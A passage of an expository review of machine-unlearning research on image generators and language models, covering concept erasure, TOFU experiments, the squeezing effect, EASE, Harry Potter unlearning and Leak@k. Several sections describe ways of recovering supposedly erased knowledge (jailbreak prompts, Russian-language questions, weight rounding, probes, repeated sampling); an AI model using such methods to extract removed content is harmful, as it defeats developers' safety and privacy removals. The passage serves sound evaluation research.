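For dog, STEREO erased the target completely but scored 1.81 out of 100 for preserving its neighbours. ESD preserved nearly all the neighbours but still drew a dog in a quarter of its pictures when the prompt asked for one. For castle, AdvUnlearn erased the target and kept most of the neighbours. SEOT's castle result looks even better, but its erasure is less secure. When prompts hinted at a castle without naming it, with words like "moat" and "drawbridge", SEOT still drew one in 6.5% of pictures, compared with only 9.5% for the original model. STEREO heavily damaged even castle's neighbours, which is consistent with the theory because the bound sets a minimum for the damage, and a crude method can do much more.

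### Are a dog's neighbours damaged or erased?

The neighbours that Wang and colleagues found for dog were puppy, labrador, husky, beagle and retriever, which are all dogs. A developer who wants a model to stop drawing dogs would presumably want it to stop drawing beagles too. Saha and colleagues would count it as evasion if the model still drew beagles, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as damage if the model no longer can. STEREO's 1.81 is therefore either the worst result in the table or close to the best, depending on what the developer meant by "dog". Because the scoring treats breeds as separate concepts, it also counts an erasure as successful if the model draws a labrador when asked for a dog and the classifier labels the image "labrador".

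Cat is a better example of damage. Its neighbours were kitten, lynx, leopard, tiger and cheetah, and most people who wanted to erase house cats would want to keep tigers. The overlap was 0.77, and STEREO left neighbour preservation at 27.6. Together with the wine glass example, this shows that erasure harms distinct concepts, even if the dog example overstates the damage.

The theorem is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows that erasing a concept must move the activations of overlapping concepts by at least some minimum amount, but not that this movement visibly harms pictures of those concepts. L only sets an upper limit on how much a picture changes for a given movement, so the picture may not change at all.

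The second step of the proof also assumes that prompts for other concepts fall in the shared region at a rate of at least κ, as Wang and colleagues state in an appendix. For dog, that would mean at least 89% of all prompts about other things. Dog's five neighbours make up only 8% of the 64 other concepts in their vocabulary, and they report that overlap with the rest is negligible. The assumption might be reasonable for an average over close neighbours, but the theorem uses an average over all other concepts, for which it can't hold.

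The argument therefore rests mainly on the experiments. Averaged over five targets, none of the 13 methods tested both suppressed the target in more than 90% of pictures and kept neighbour preservation above 80. Among the individual targets, any method achieved both only for castle and snake, which had the lowest overlaps (0.27 and 0.37). However, overlap predicts the size of the damage less well than the choice of method does. Across five further targets, average neighbour preservation fell only from 65.0 to 58.8 as overlap rose from 0.37 to 0.83.

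The overlap figures also depend on the model and on when in the drawing process they are measured. Castle's overlap was 0.27 halfway through drawing but 0.77 near the start, and it was 0.72 in SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion. The ranking of concepts by overlap was more stable than the figures themselves. In FLUX, a newer image generator, the researchers couldn't obtain a meaningful overlap, but neighbouring concepts were still damaged. ESD cut neighbour preservation for dog, cat and castle to between 36 and 41, while preservation of unrelated concepts stayed above 95.

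### Attempts to spare the neighbours

Some methods try to protect nearby concepts during erasure. CPE adds small trainable gates to the model and penalises changes in its response to other concepts. TRUST looks for the parts of the network most associated with the target and fine-tunes only those. SAFREE filters the prompt while the model runs. Wang and colleagues included all three, and the table gives averages over their five main targets.

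| Method | Designed to protect other concepts | Target gone when named | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | No | 80.6% | 88.6 |
| TRUST | Yes | 94.2% | 76.4 |
| CPE | Yes | 99.6% | 71.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | No | 98.5% | 71.5 |
| SAFREE | Yes | 91.4% | 64.7 |
| RECE | No | 99.4% | 56.1 |
| STEREO | No | 99.8% | 18.0 |

CPE suppressed the named target about as well as STEREO and preserved four times as much of the neighbourhood, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable. But CPE barely improved on AdvUnlearn. TRUST scored about five points higher than AdvUnlearn on neighbour preservation and about four points lower on erasure, while SAFREE did worse on both. These methods have a less severe trade-off between erasure and preservation than the crudest erasers, but they aren't much better than the best of the others.

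Sparse autoencoders are potentially more precise because they let a developer switch off a single feature. SAeUron does this while the model generates an image. In Wang and colleagues' tests, it preserved neighbours fairly well for horse (82.5) and cat (85.6), but prompts that only hinted at the target still produced a horse in 39.5% of pictures and a cat in 37.5%. For dog, neighbour preservation fell to 4.3, almost as low as under STEREO, and 22% of pictures still showed a dog when the prompt asked for one. A feature can reliably indicate that a picture contains a dog without being the only thing the model uses to draw one, and the model may also need that feature to draw beagles.

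VisualErase, the method that Xiang and colleagues introduced, acts on the drawing process itself. They paired pictures of the target with edited copies that lack it, such as a Van Gogh and a realistic rendering of the same scene. Training then teaches the model to clean up a noisy version of the first picture into the second. If z_t is the noisy latent, z_ref is the latent of the edited copy, and α_t and σ_t are the amounts of picture and noise in the mixture, the model learns to predict

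ε* = (z_t − α_t z_ref)/σ_t.

Suppose one number in the latent is 1 for the Van Gogh and 0.4 for the realistic copy. Suppose also that α_t is 0.8, σ_t is 0.6 and the random noise is 0.5. The noisy value is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. Ordinary training would teach the model to predict the true noise, 0.5. VisualErase teaches it to predict (1.1 − 0.8 × 0.4)/0.6 = 1.3. Subtracting that much noise leaves the realistic copy, so in effect the model learns to treat Van Gogh's style as noise.

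VisualErase applies this target both with the ordinary prompt and with an empty one, and the empty prompt matters more. Text-free inversion still recovered Van Gogh's style in 66% of cases when training used only the ordinary prompt, in 2% when it used only the empty prompt, and in none when it used both. Another training term keeps the model's behaviour on the edited copies unchanged, which limited the loss of general quality. FID on everyday scenes was 14.7 with this term and 22.0 without it, compared with 14.0 for the original model and 15.8 for STEREO.

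The result for nudity depends on the detection method. Under text-free inversion, NudeNet, a standard detector, flagged 19.5% of cases, while Xiang and colleagues' own rule flagged none. Their rule is probably more accurate, because they show examples where NudeNet mistook clothed people, armour and puppets for nudity. But it missed 4 of the 19 real cases of nudity in the set they used to tune it, so the true rate may be slightly above zero.

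VisualErase makes a large difference to recovery without a prompt. Its effect on the trade-off with neighbouring concepts is unknown, because Xiang and colleagues measured side effects only on general image quality. A model could score well on everyday scenes and still be much worse at imitating other painters who used thick brushstrokes and strong colours. The researchers also didn't try fine-tuning the erased model on a few Van Gogh paintings, a kind of test that ESD and UCE failed.

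## Invented authors: forgotten answers that return as paraphrases

The studies of image generators had no version of the model that had never learned the target. With language models, researchers can get one by inventing the facts, as Kaleem did. TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning), a benchmark from 2024, contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, including their birthplaces, genres and awards. GPT-4 made up these details, so they can't have been in a model's original training data, as Li, Wang and colleagues point out in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025).

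A researcher first trains an existing model on all 4,000 question-and-answer pairs until it answers them almost perfectly, then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. To get the retrained reference model, the researcher trains an untouched copy of the existing model on only the authors outside the forget set. With a 10% forget set, this takes very little training, because there are only 3,600 short pairs.

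The forget set also contains everything the model ever learned about the forgotten authors, so untraining and unlearning, which Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish, have the same reference model here. But the setup is less realistic, because a real fact may appear in thousands of documents, while each TOFU fact comes from a handful of sentences.

### Two ways to push an answer down

Gradient ascent minimises

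L_GA = average over the forget set of log π(y | x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x. The logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering this loss long after the model has stopped giving the answer, and damage the rest of the model as it does so.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Kaleem also tested, compares the current probability with π₀, the probability before unlearning:

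L_NPO = (2/β) × average of log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y | x)/π₀(y | x).

This loss can't fall below zero. Its gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). That factor is 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 0.5, it drops to 0.18 once an answer is a hundred times less likely than it was at the start, so training concentrates on the answers the model still gives readily.

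Both losses depend only on the answers in the forget set, and neither specifies what the model should say instead. But the probabilities of all possible answers must sum to 1, so other answers gain whatever the target loses. Suppose the target's probability falls to zero and the other answers keep their proportions to one another. They now share a total of 1, where they used to share 1 − p_target, so each one's probability becomes

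p′ = p/(1 − p_target).

For example, a model might give a probability of 0.70 to the sentence in the forget set, 0.20 to a paraphrase of it and 0.10 to everything else. If the sentence is removed and the remaining probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the paraphrase rises to 0.20/0.30 = 0.67 and everything else to 0.33. The model never repeats the original sentence, but the chance that it reveals the fact falls only from 90% to 67%.

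### "She mainly writes in English"

Li and colleagues tried both losses on Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with a 10% forget set. They asked each question once and always took the most likely next token.

One question was about the professions of an invented author's parents. Before unlearning, the model's answer was that the father was a mechanic and the mother a florist. After unlearning by gradient ascent, it just repeated the word "always". Three standard scores measure the probability of the original answer, the overlap in wording with it, and the probability of true answers relative to false ones. All three fell to zero, the result expected from perfect forgetting. But gradient ascent had broken a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, which produced the same repetition for the authors it was supposed to keep, for real authors and for general facts.

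NPO left the model fluent. For another question, about which language the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa writes in, the original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original answer had dropped from 0.98 to 0.06 and the overlap in wording from 1.00 to 0.20, so unlearning appeared to have worked by both measures. Yet the model gave the fact in its first reply, without resampling or a new question.

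A model that had never heard of Hsiao might also guess English, so this reply doesn't prove much. The comparison with a retrained model is better evidence. Li and colleagues collected a range of answers that the original model might have given to the forget-set questions and sorted them by probability into the top 20%, the next 40% and the bottom 40%. A second language model judged how similar each answer was in meaning to the original answer. The top 20% were the most similar. The NPO model's answers ranked just below them and above the middle group, while the retrained model's answers were considerably less similar. Luck can't explain the difference, because the retrained model makes lucky guesses too.

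They also tracked the three bands during unlearning. Under both methods, the most likely alternatives became even more likely at first. Their probability later collapsed under gradient ascent, along with the rest of the model's output, but stayed high under NPO.

### The squeezing effect

Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect, a term from earlier work on fine-tuning. The effect can favour paraphrases even more than the formula for p′ suggests.

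A language model first computes a raw score z for every candidate and then converts the scores into probabilities, p = e^z/Σe^z. If training lowered only the target's score, the other candidates would keep their proportions, as the formula assumes. But a training step changes the other scores too. To a first approximation, one step changes the log-probability of any answer y′ by

Δ log π(y′) ≈ −η A K G.

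Here η is the step size. G measures how the loss changes with each score for the answer the developer is unlearning. K measures how much a weight change made for that answer also shifts the scores for y′, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability.

For gradient ascent, G = e − p, where e is 1 for the target and 0 for every other candidate. (Li and colleagues print this term with the opposite sign, which would make the target more likely.) If each score could move independently, one step would change the scores by η(p − e). In the example above, with η = 1, the original sentence's score falls by 0.30, the paraphrase's rises by 0.20, and the score of everything else, treated as one answer, rises by 0.10. Each alternative's score rises in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternative's lead over the others grows with every step.

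| Steps of gradient ascent | Original sentence | Paraphrase | Other answers | Reveals the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 1 | 59% | 28% | 13% | 87% |
| 3 | 24% | 59% | 18% | 82% |
| 5 | 2% | 89% | 10% | 90% |

After five steps the original sentence has almost disappeared, and the model reveals the fact as often as it did at the start.

Scores don't move independently in a real network. The word "English" appears in both the original sentence and the paraphrase, so making it less likely in one should make it less likely in the other. This carry-over, which K describes, works against the squeezing. We can't tell from the equation alone which effect is stronger, but the curves that Li and colleagues measured suggest that squeezing is stronger early in training, at least in this model.

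### Unlearning the model's own answers

Their remedy is to also unlearn the model's "beliefs", the answers it would otherwise give most confidently. They tested two versions. The first, BS-T, works on single tokens. At each position in the answer, it lowers the probability of both the target token, with weight 1 − λ, and the model's own k most likely tokens, with weight λ.

The theory supports this version less than Li and colleagues suggest. If the k most likely tokens hold nearly all the probability, G becomes (1 − λ)(e − p), which is ordinary gradient ascent with smaller steps. With λ = 0.5, the changes in the example shrink to −0.15, +0.10 and +0.05, so the paraphrase still becomes more likely relative to the original sentence.

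BS-S targets paraphrases more directly. It samples up to five whole answers per question from the model and adds them to the forget set, so the model can be trained to forget an answer like "She mainly writes in English" too.

Both versions steadily lowered the probability of the original answers and of the likely alternatives. The judge also rated their answers as more natural and less similar to the originals than the other methods' answers. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's overall score, which combines forgetting, fluency, and accuracy on everything the model should still know.

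| Forget set | NPO | BS-T | BS-S | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 5% | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

BS-S beat NPO every time, but by only 0.01 with the largest forget set, and it fell well short of the retrained model with the smallest. The advantage was larger on an older model, Llama 2 7B. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with a 10% forget set, BS-S scored 0.58 and NPO scored 0.30. But SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that doesn't specifically address paraphrases, also scored 0.58, so the improvement over NPO may not come from countering the squeezing effect.

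The overall score is also a flawed measure of removal, because its forgetting part keeps rising after a model has passed the reference, which is the retrained model. In the same test, gradient ascent scored 0.90 for forgetting, while the retrained model scored 0.54. Gradient ascent still got an overall score of zero, but only because it had made the model useless.

### When the probability scatters instead

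A paraphrase can replace a suppressed answer only if the model already gave it a reasonable probability. Suppose a model gives the target token a probability of 0.99 and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over 1,000 unrelated tokens. Suppressing the target completely raises each of the others from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000. They are still equally likely, so the model picks words almost at random.

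In *ReLearn*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compare the five most likely next tokens before and after unlearning on KnowUnDo, a benchmark of synthetic private details. Llama 2 7B often had several plausible candidates. After NPO, the second most likely token became the most likely, and sometimes it also revealed private information. After gradient ascent, the probability spread over random tokens. Gemma 2 2B usually had one dominant candidate, and its probability went straight to random tokens. They call these shifts a probability seesaw.

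The explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues illustrate it with only a few examples, and Llama and Gemma differ in more than confidence. The researchers also inferred Llama's two-stage sequence from models trained with different methods. The curves from Li and colleagues support that sequence for gradient ascent, since the likely alternatives rose before they collapsed. The simplified calculation above doesn't predict the collapse. Presumably, because the answers share weights, pushing down the target eventually lowers the runner-up too.

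A model that gives scattered output can still retain the facts. Xu and colleagues rounded the weights of the unlearned models to a coarser number format, and the forgetting rate fell by 9.7% for gradient ascent and 18.2% for NPO. A standard jailbreak prompt, written to bypass a model's restrictions, lowered it by 5.0% and 9.1%. Rounding the weights can't add facts about an invented person, so some of those facts must have survived the unlearning.

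Their own method, ReLearn, sets the substitute in advance, much as an anchor does for an image generator. Another language model writes several versions of each question in the forget set and pairs them with answers that are relevant but vague. Ordinary training then teaches the model to give those answers. For example, when asked how fans can contact one invented person, the model should mention "conventional electronic communication channels" rather than give her email address.

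On TOFU with Llama 2 7B, ReLearn was scored as having forgotten 81% of the target facts, and it kept 98% of the others. A version of NPO that also trained on the retained authors forgot nearly all of the target facts but kept only 54% of the others. GPT-4o rated the fluency of answers about forgotten authors at 4.76 out of 5 for ReLearn and 1.25 for this version of NPO.

ReLearn may do more than hide the answer. Xu and colleagues checked which words successive layers favoured for one invented postal address. The original model's layers favoured the answer itself, while the ReLearn model's favoured general words such as "located" and "address". But this is one example, and ReLearn trains models to give fluent, vague answers, which they could do even if the facts were still in their weights.

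### How much to suppress

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, also start from the problem that the lost probability may simply move to a synonym. Their method, PALU, makes the most likely candidates equally likely. It takes the K tokens with the highest scores and minimises

(1/K) Σ (z_i − c)²,

which pulls all their scores towards the same value c. It does this only for the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase, on the assumption that a model that starts the phrase differently will not get back to the secret.

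On forget quality, a measure on which the retrained model scores 1, PALU scored 0.71 on Llama 2 7B and 0.92 on Llama 3.1 8B with a 5% forget set. NPO scored 0.63 on both. But a model never trained on an author would still assign some guesses a higher probability than others, and some of those guesses would be right. Exact memorisation measures the share of tokens in the forgotten answers that a model predicts correctly. The retrained version of Llama 2 scored 0.67, presumably because the questions make much of the wording predictable. PALU's version scored 0.59, so it predicted those answers less accurately than a model that was never trained on them.

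Cong and colleagues call a general version of this problem the suppression-scope dilemma. If a developer suppresses too few answers, the model reveals the fact in paraphrases, but suppressing every answer that could reveal it also removes answers that the retrained model would still give.

Let A be the set of answers that the developer suppresses, and let ρ be the probability that the retrained model would give one of them. Suppose the developer allows the unlearned model to give them with probability at most α, which is less than ρ. Then

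TV(retrained, unlearned) ≥ ρ − α.

Total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that two models give to the same set of answers. A is one such set, and the gap there is at least ρ − α, so TV is at least ρ − α.

Suppose the retrained model would guess 30% of the time that Hsiao writes in English, and a developer suppresses every answer that mentions English until such answers make up 1% of the suppressed model's output. The distance between the two models is then at least 0.29. Someone who saw a single answer and had to say which model it came from could be right at least 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

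This bound doesn't rule out suppressing paraphrases. If the developer let the model answer "English" 30% of the time, the bound would be zero, however many paraphrases A contained. But a developer who can't afford to retrain the model doesn't know ρ, and the methods described so far make the answers less likely without estimating ρ.

### Subtracting what the forget set added

Cong and colleagues propose to estimate how much the forget set changed each answer, and to undo only that change. Let p_D be the probability of an answer in the model trained on everything, and p_R its probability in the retrained model. Then

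log p_R = log p_D − Δ, where Δ = log p_D − log p_R.

If the full model says "English" 90% of the time and the retrained model would say it 30% of the time, then Δ is log 3, and the correction divides the answer's probability by three rather than reducing it to zero. This formula is true by definition, so the only difficulty is estimating Δ without the retrained model.

Their method, EASE, estimates Δ with two small assistants made from the model's own layers. The deletion assistant learns the forget set together with the retained examples closest to it in meaning. The compensation assistant learns only those nearby retained examples. As the full model writes, EASE combines the scores of all three for its likely next tokens:

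z_EASE = z − β⁻z⁻ + β⁺z⁺,

where z⁻ comes from the deletion assistant, z⁺ from the compensation assistant, and β⁻ and β⁺ set their strengths. Subtracting the deletion assistant's scores lowers the forgotten answers but also some retained ones, and adding the compensation assistant's scores is meant to restore the retained ones. Choosing the right nearby examples matters a great deal. When Cong and colleagues picked them at random, the overall score on one TOFU test fell from 0.59 to 0.34.

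A test of whether EASE could separate forgotten knowledge from retained knowledge used 232 questions, each about both a forgotten author and a retained one. The test used Llama 3.2 1B with a 1% forget set and measured how much the model's wording overlapped with each correct answer.

| Model | Overlap with forgotten answer | Overlap with retained answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.374 | 0.255 |
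| Retrained | 0.282 | 0.246 |
| NPO | 0.310 | 0.165 |
| ULD | 0.315 | 0.249 |
| EASE | 0.245 | 0.259 |

ULD is an earlier method that also corrects a model's scores with an assistant. EASE's overlap with the forgotten answers is 22.2% lower than ULD's, which Cong and colleagues present as a reduction in leakage. But the retrained model, which has nothing to leak, has an overlap of 0.282. EASE is 0.037 below that and ULD is 0.033 above it, so ULD did very slightly better on this measure by the paper's standard of matching the retrained model.

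EASE also did better than ULD in another comparison. Cong and colleagues measured how strongly each model preferred true answers to false ones across the forget set, and compared the spread of results with the retrained model's. The divergence was 0.016 for EASE and 0.050 for ULD, where zero is a perfect match. The uncertainty ranges overlap (0.013 to 0.078 for EASE, 0.025 to 0.132 for ULD), so the ranking isn't certain.

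EASE leaves the original model's weights unchanged, so even a perfect match would only conceal the facts. As with steering, anyone who can switch EASE off can recover the facts about the forgotten authors.

### Damage to things nobody asked to remove

EASE protects the retained examples that are closest in meaning to the forget set. Unlearning may also damage knowledge that this selection would miss. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning some real people, companies, medical terms and social groups damaged knowledge of others with overlapping internal representations.

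The experiments tested gradient ascent and NPO on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models answered questions about what each entity was, what category it belonged to and what people associated with it, and another model scored the answers from 0 to 1. When the entities to be unlearned overlapped strongly with a second group that was not meant to be unlearned, the second group's score fell by 0.331 on average. Unlearning the same number of randomly chosen entities lowered it by only 0.052. In the worst case, gradient ascent on Llama cut the score for social groups from 0.850 to 0.281.

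Overlap therefore seems to matter much more than the number of entities. However, the researchers matched the two requests by size, not by how thoroughly the model forgot the requested entities. If the random entities were harder to unlearn, that would explain some of the difference.

The damaged answers were not paraphrases, and often were not close in meaning. When asked what Nintendo was, one damaged model repeated the word "known". When asked about several other entities, it described an unrelated film, game or piece of software in fluent sentences. These fluent errors are harder to notice than gibberish, and a developer who checks only the requested entities would not find them.

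The overlapping entities were somewhat related, though not obviously. Their names had little text in common (0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1), while a standard measure of similarity in meaning gave 0.657. That second score is hard to interpret without the same figure for random pairs. In image generators, Wang and colleagues found that the concepts with the most overlap were closely related, such as a dog and a beagle. Here, a developer probably couldn't predict the overlaps from the names alone.

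Stronger unlearning increased both kinds of loss. When the researchers raised gradient ascent from one pass through the data to eight on a subset of the social groups, the loss for the requested entities grew from 0.033 to 0.800, and the loss for the overlapping ones grew from 0.066 to 0.855. Gentler unlearning therefore couldn't spare the overlapping entities without also leaving the requested ones largely intact.

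Li, Zhu and colleagues then tried to repair the damage by retraining the model on the harmed entities while continuing to suppress the requested ones. In Llama after gradient ascent, the harmed entities' score on general facts rose from 0.498 to 0.800, close to the original 0.842. But the requested entities' score also rose, from 0.377 to 0.590. The repair never trained the model to give correct answers about the requested entities, so much of the recovered knowledge about them had probably remained in the weights.

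## Harry Potter replaced by generic text, and what other questions bring back

The fictional writers in TOFU appear only in a few thousand short answers. Harry Potter appears in seven novels and in countless reviews, fan stories and encyclopedia entries, so a developer who wants a model to forget him has much more to suppress. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023), two Microsoft researchers, tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta. They used about one hour of processor time, compared with more than 184,000 for the model's original training. Their method sets in advance what the model should write in place of content from the books, much as an anchor sets what an image generator should produce in place of a suppressed concept.

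### Finding a generic prediction

Eldan and Russinovich give two reasons for not using gradient ascent. A model trained not to continue "Hello. My name is" with "Harry" might unlearn how people introduce themselves. A model trained not to name Ron as Harry's best friend would name Hermione instead, a simple case of what Li and colleagues later called the squeezing effect. They wanted to replace every token in the books with the token a model would predict if it had never read them.

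Their first way of estimating this was to train a copy of the model further on the books, together with synthetic discussions of them. The tokens whose scores rise during this training are likely to be specific to Harry Potter. The formula lowers those scores and leaves the others alone:

v_generic = v_base − α × ReLU(v_reinforced − v_base).

v_base is the original model's scores for every possible next token, v_reinforced is the further-trained copy's scores, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. They set α to 5. The table below applies the formula to made-up scores for the token after "Harry went back to class, where he saw".

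| Next token | Original model | Further-trained copy | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 8 | 9 | 3 |
| Hermione | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| the | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| his | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The substitute is "the" because it has the highest generic score. Without ReLU, the score for "his" would rise to 10 and be the highest, only because the extra training had made "his" less likely.

The formula fails if the extra training raises Hermione's score but lowers Ron's, because Ron's score then stays higher. It also does little where the original model is already almost certain of a name. Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second step, in which GPT-4 listed expressions peculiar to the books and suggested a generic replacement for each. This produced a dictionary of about 1,500 terms. Hogwarts became "Mystic Academy", Quidditch became "Skyball" and Ron became "Tom". They then ran the original model on the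 books with these replacements and used its scores in place of v_base in the formula.

Finally, Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned the original model on the real text of the books, with the generic predictions as the correct answers. The names in the input stayed the same, so the model learned to continue a sentence about Harry Potter as if it were about someone else. The aim was to break the link between Harry Potter and magic, and replacing "Harry" with "Jon" inside the model would not have done that. The model would still have contained everything it had learned about the character, so a user could have asked about Jon and translated the answer back.

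Both steps contributed to the result. Without the dictionary, the model still named Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could suppress knowledge of the books equally well, but the model lost more of its general ability.

### What the model wrote instead

| Prompt | Original model | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Who is Harry Potter? | The hero of J.K. Rowling's novels | A British actor who also writes and directs |
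| Harry Potter's two best friends are | Ron and Hermione | "a talking cat and a dragon" |
| Ron and Hermione went | To the Gryffindor common room | "to the park to play some basketball" |
| A sentence about a burning scar that ends "walking towards the great hall at" | Hogwarts | "the castle" |

The training was designed to redirect the model, so this result, as with an anchor, shows only that the training worked. The cat and the dragon are a weak sign that the model still associates the name with fantasy, since nothing else in that prompt suggests it.

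Eldan and Russinovich also measured how familiar the model seemed with the books. They gave it 300 prompts and awarded a full point for each completion that revealed a name or detail unique to Harry Potter, and a fifth of a point for one that only shared the books' themes. The average score fell from 0.290 to 0.007. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability that the next word would be "magic" fell from 22% to almost zero, while the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%. Scores on general benchmarks fell by about one or two percentage points.

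Eldan and Russinovich found a few leaks themselves. The unlearned model still completed a sentence about a wizarding insult with "Mudblood". When asked for famous fictional schools, it listed "Hogwarts School for Magic" but attributed it to a "Harry Hex" series by another author. They thought these leaks came from material outside the books, which their forget set didn't cover. In the terms used by Triantafillou and colleagues, the forget set S was much smaller than S_full. Eldan and Russinovich also warned that their tests might miss cleverer ways of extracting the knowledge, and released the model so that others could try.

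### Eight more tests

Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) repeated the familiarity test in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* and found that the unlearned model scored 77% below the original, compared with a drop of 98% in Eldan and Russinovich's own figures. The suppression held up fairly well under some changes to the prompts. In Spanish and Russian, the unlearned model still showed less familiarity than the original, though the original did poorly in those languages too. Jailbreak prompts raised the unlearned model's score only modestly. Telling the original model to pretend it knew nothing about Harry Potter suppressed its knowledge of the books less than unlearning did.

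However, the familiarity test gives higher scores for producing words like "Hogwarts", which the training discouraged. Lynch and colleagues therefore wrote 1,239 trivia questions with GPT-4's help. In one version, the model only had to choose between A and B, so it could answer without using vocabulary from the books, and most of the gap between the original and unlearned models disappeared. On questions that required a short written answer, the unlearned model did better than the original.

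The trivia results are the strongest evidence that the model kept its knowledge of the books. However, the model was compared only with the original, not with one never trained on the books. Even a model without that training could get many of the easy two-choice questions right, because the wrong answer was often implausible. The missing comparison matters less for the written answers, which are much harder to guess.

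In another test, Lynch and colleagues gave the model the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series, which raised its familiarity score. This is weaker evidence, because a model that had never been trained on the books could have picked up names from the summaries. They tried to keep the answers to their prompts out of the summaries, but even the short one names Ron, Hermione, Hogwarts and Voldemort. Further training on excerpts also brought back much of the familiarity.

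Unlearning also made the model less familiar with four of five related topics, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Whether losing some knowledge of the films counts as damage depends, as with the beagles, on what the developer wanted to remove.

*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) describes using questions in Russian to recover Harry Potter facts after unlearning. Its examples are weaker evidence than this description suggests. Asked who Dumbledore is in the Harry Potter books, the model answers that he is a character in Harry Potter novels by J.K. Rowling, which adds only the author's name to what was in the question. The answer about Severus Snape is better evidence, since it describes him in Russian as a teacher at a school of magic.

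### Reading the inner layers

Lynch and colleagues also trained probes to read the right answer to each two-choice question from the model's activations. On easy questions, the probes worked equally well on the unlearned and original models. On hard questions, where the wrong answers also came from the world of the books, they did somewhat worse on the unlearned model. The hard questions are more informative because their answers are harder to guess from general plausibility, and the results on them suggest that unlearning weakened the knowledge without removing it.

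This fits the theoretical argument of the September 2026 paper *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's inner layers can encode information the model no longer outputs. *Suppression is not Deletion* (2026) found something similar in models that write code. Developers may want such a model to forget outdated features of a software library. After four kinds of unlearning, simple probes could still distinguish these features from the current ones.

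A developer might reasonably keep that distinction, because a model that can recognise an outdated feature is better placed to avoid it, just as Claude seemed to use its representation of France to avoid answering "France". As with Kaleem's models, the useful comparison is with probes on a model that never learned the material.

### Asking the same question many times

The tests described so far mostly took one answer per question, and many researchers set the model to always pick the most likely next token. A chatbot usually samples each token at random according to its probability, so it can give a different answer each time. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured the chance that at least one of k sampled answers reveals the fact the model was meant to forget.

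Suppose a model reveals a fact in 2% of its answers to a particular question. The chance that one answer doesn't reveal it is 0.98. If the answers are independent, the chance that none of 50 answers reveals it is 0.98 multiplied by itself 50 times, which is about 0.36. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.02)^50 ≈ 0.64.

A user who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of seeing the fact, but someone who asks only once would probably conclude that the model has forgotten it.

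To measure this without drawing many separate batches of k answers, Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled n = 200 answers to each question. If c of them leak, the share of possible batches of k answers that contain at least one leak is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b answers from a. With four leaks in 200 answers and k = 50, this gives 69%. The estimate for any one set of 200 answers can be above or below the true value, but on average it is correct.

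They applied this to TOFU with a 10% forget set, using Llama 3.2 1B. Another model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. BLUR-NPO, in the table below, is a variant of NPO, and RULE is their own method.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| Retrained | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
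| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The retrained model had never seen the forgotten authors, yet it answered 62% of the questions about them correctly at least once in 128 attempts. Those answers must be guesses or mistakes by the judge, so most of NPO's 74.5% is not evidence of surviving knowledge. But NPO still scored 12 points above the retrained model, almost half of the original model's 26-point lead, and that difference is the evidence that some knowledge survived.

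An example from a second benchmark, which uses BBC news articles, shows how a guess can look like a leak. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. After NPO, the model's most likely answer was an irrelevant sentence about debris, but one of 64 sampled answers gave 669. A number close to 666 is a natural guess, and the retrained model, which had never seen the article, also gave 669 in one of its 64 answers.

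Leak rates also rise more slowly with repeated asking than the calculation for a single question might suggest. If NPO had a 20.6% chance of leaking on every question, eight answers to each would reveal 84% of the facts. The measured figure was 47.6%, because the leaks were concentrated in some questions and rare in others. A 2% average across a test therefore doesn't imply a 64% average after 50 answers. If the model always leaked on 2% of the questions and never on the rest, the average would stay at 2% however many times each question was asked.

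How much a model leaks also depends on the sampling settings. Temperature controls how even the token probabilities are, while top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. Repeated sampling on TOFU revealed little more with top-p at 0.2, even at a high temperature, whereas top-p at 1 kept unlikely tokens available. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that an unlearned model may rarely choose the first token of a secret, but once it does, it gives the remaining tokens high probability. PALU relies on the same pattern by acting on the first few tokens of each sensitive phrase.

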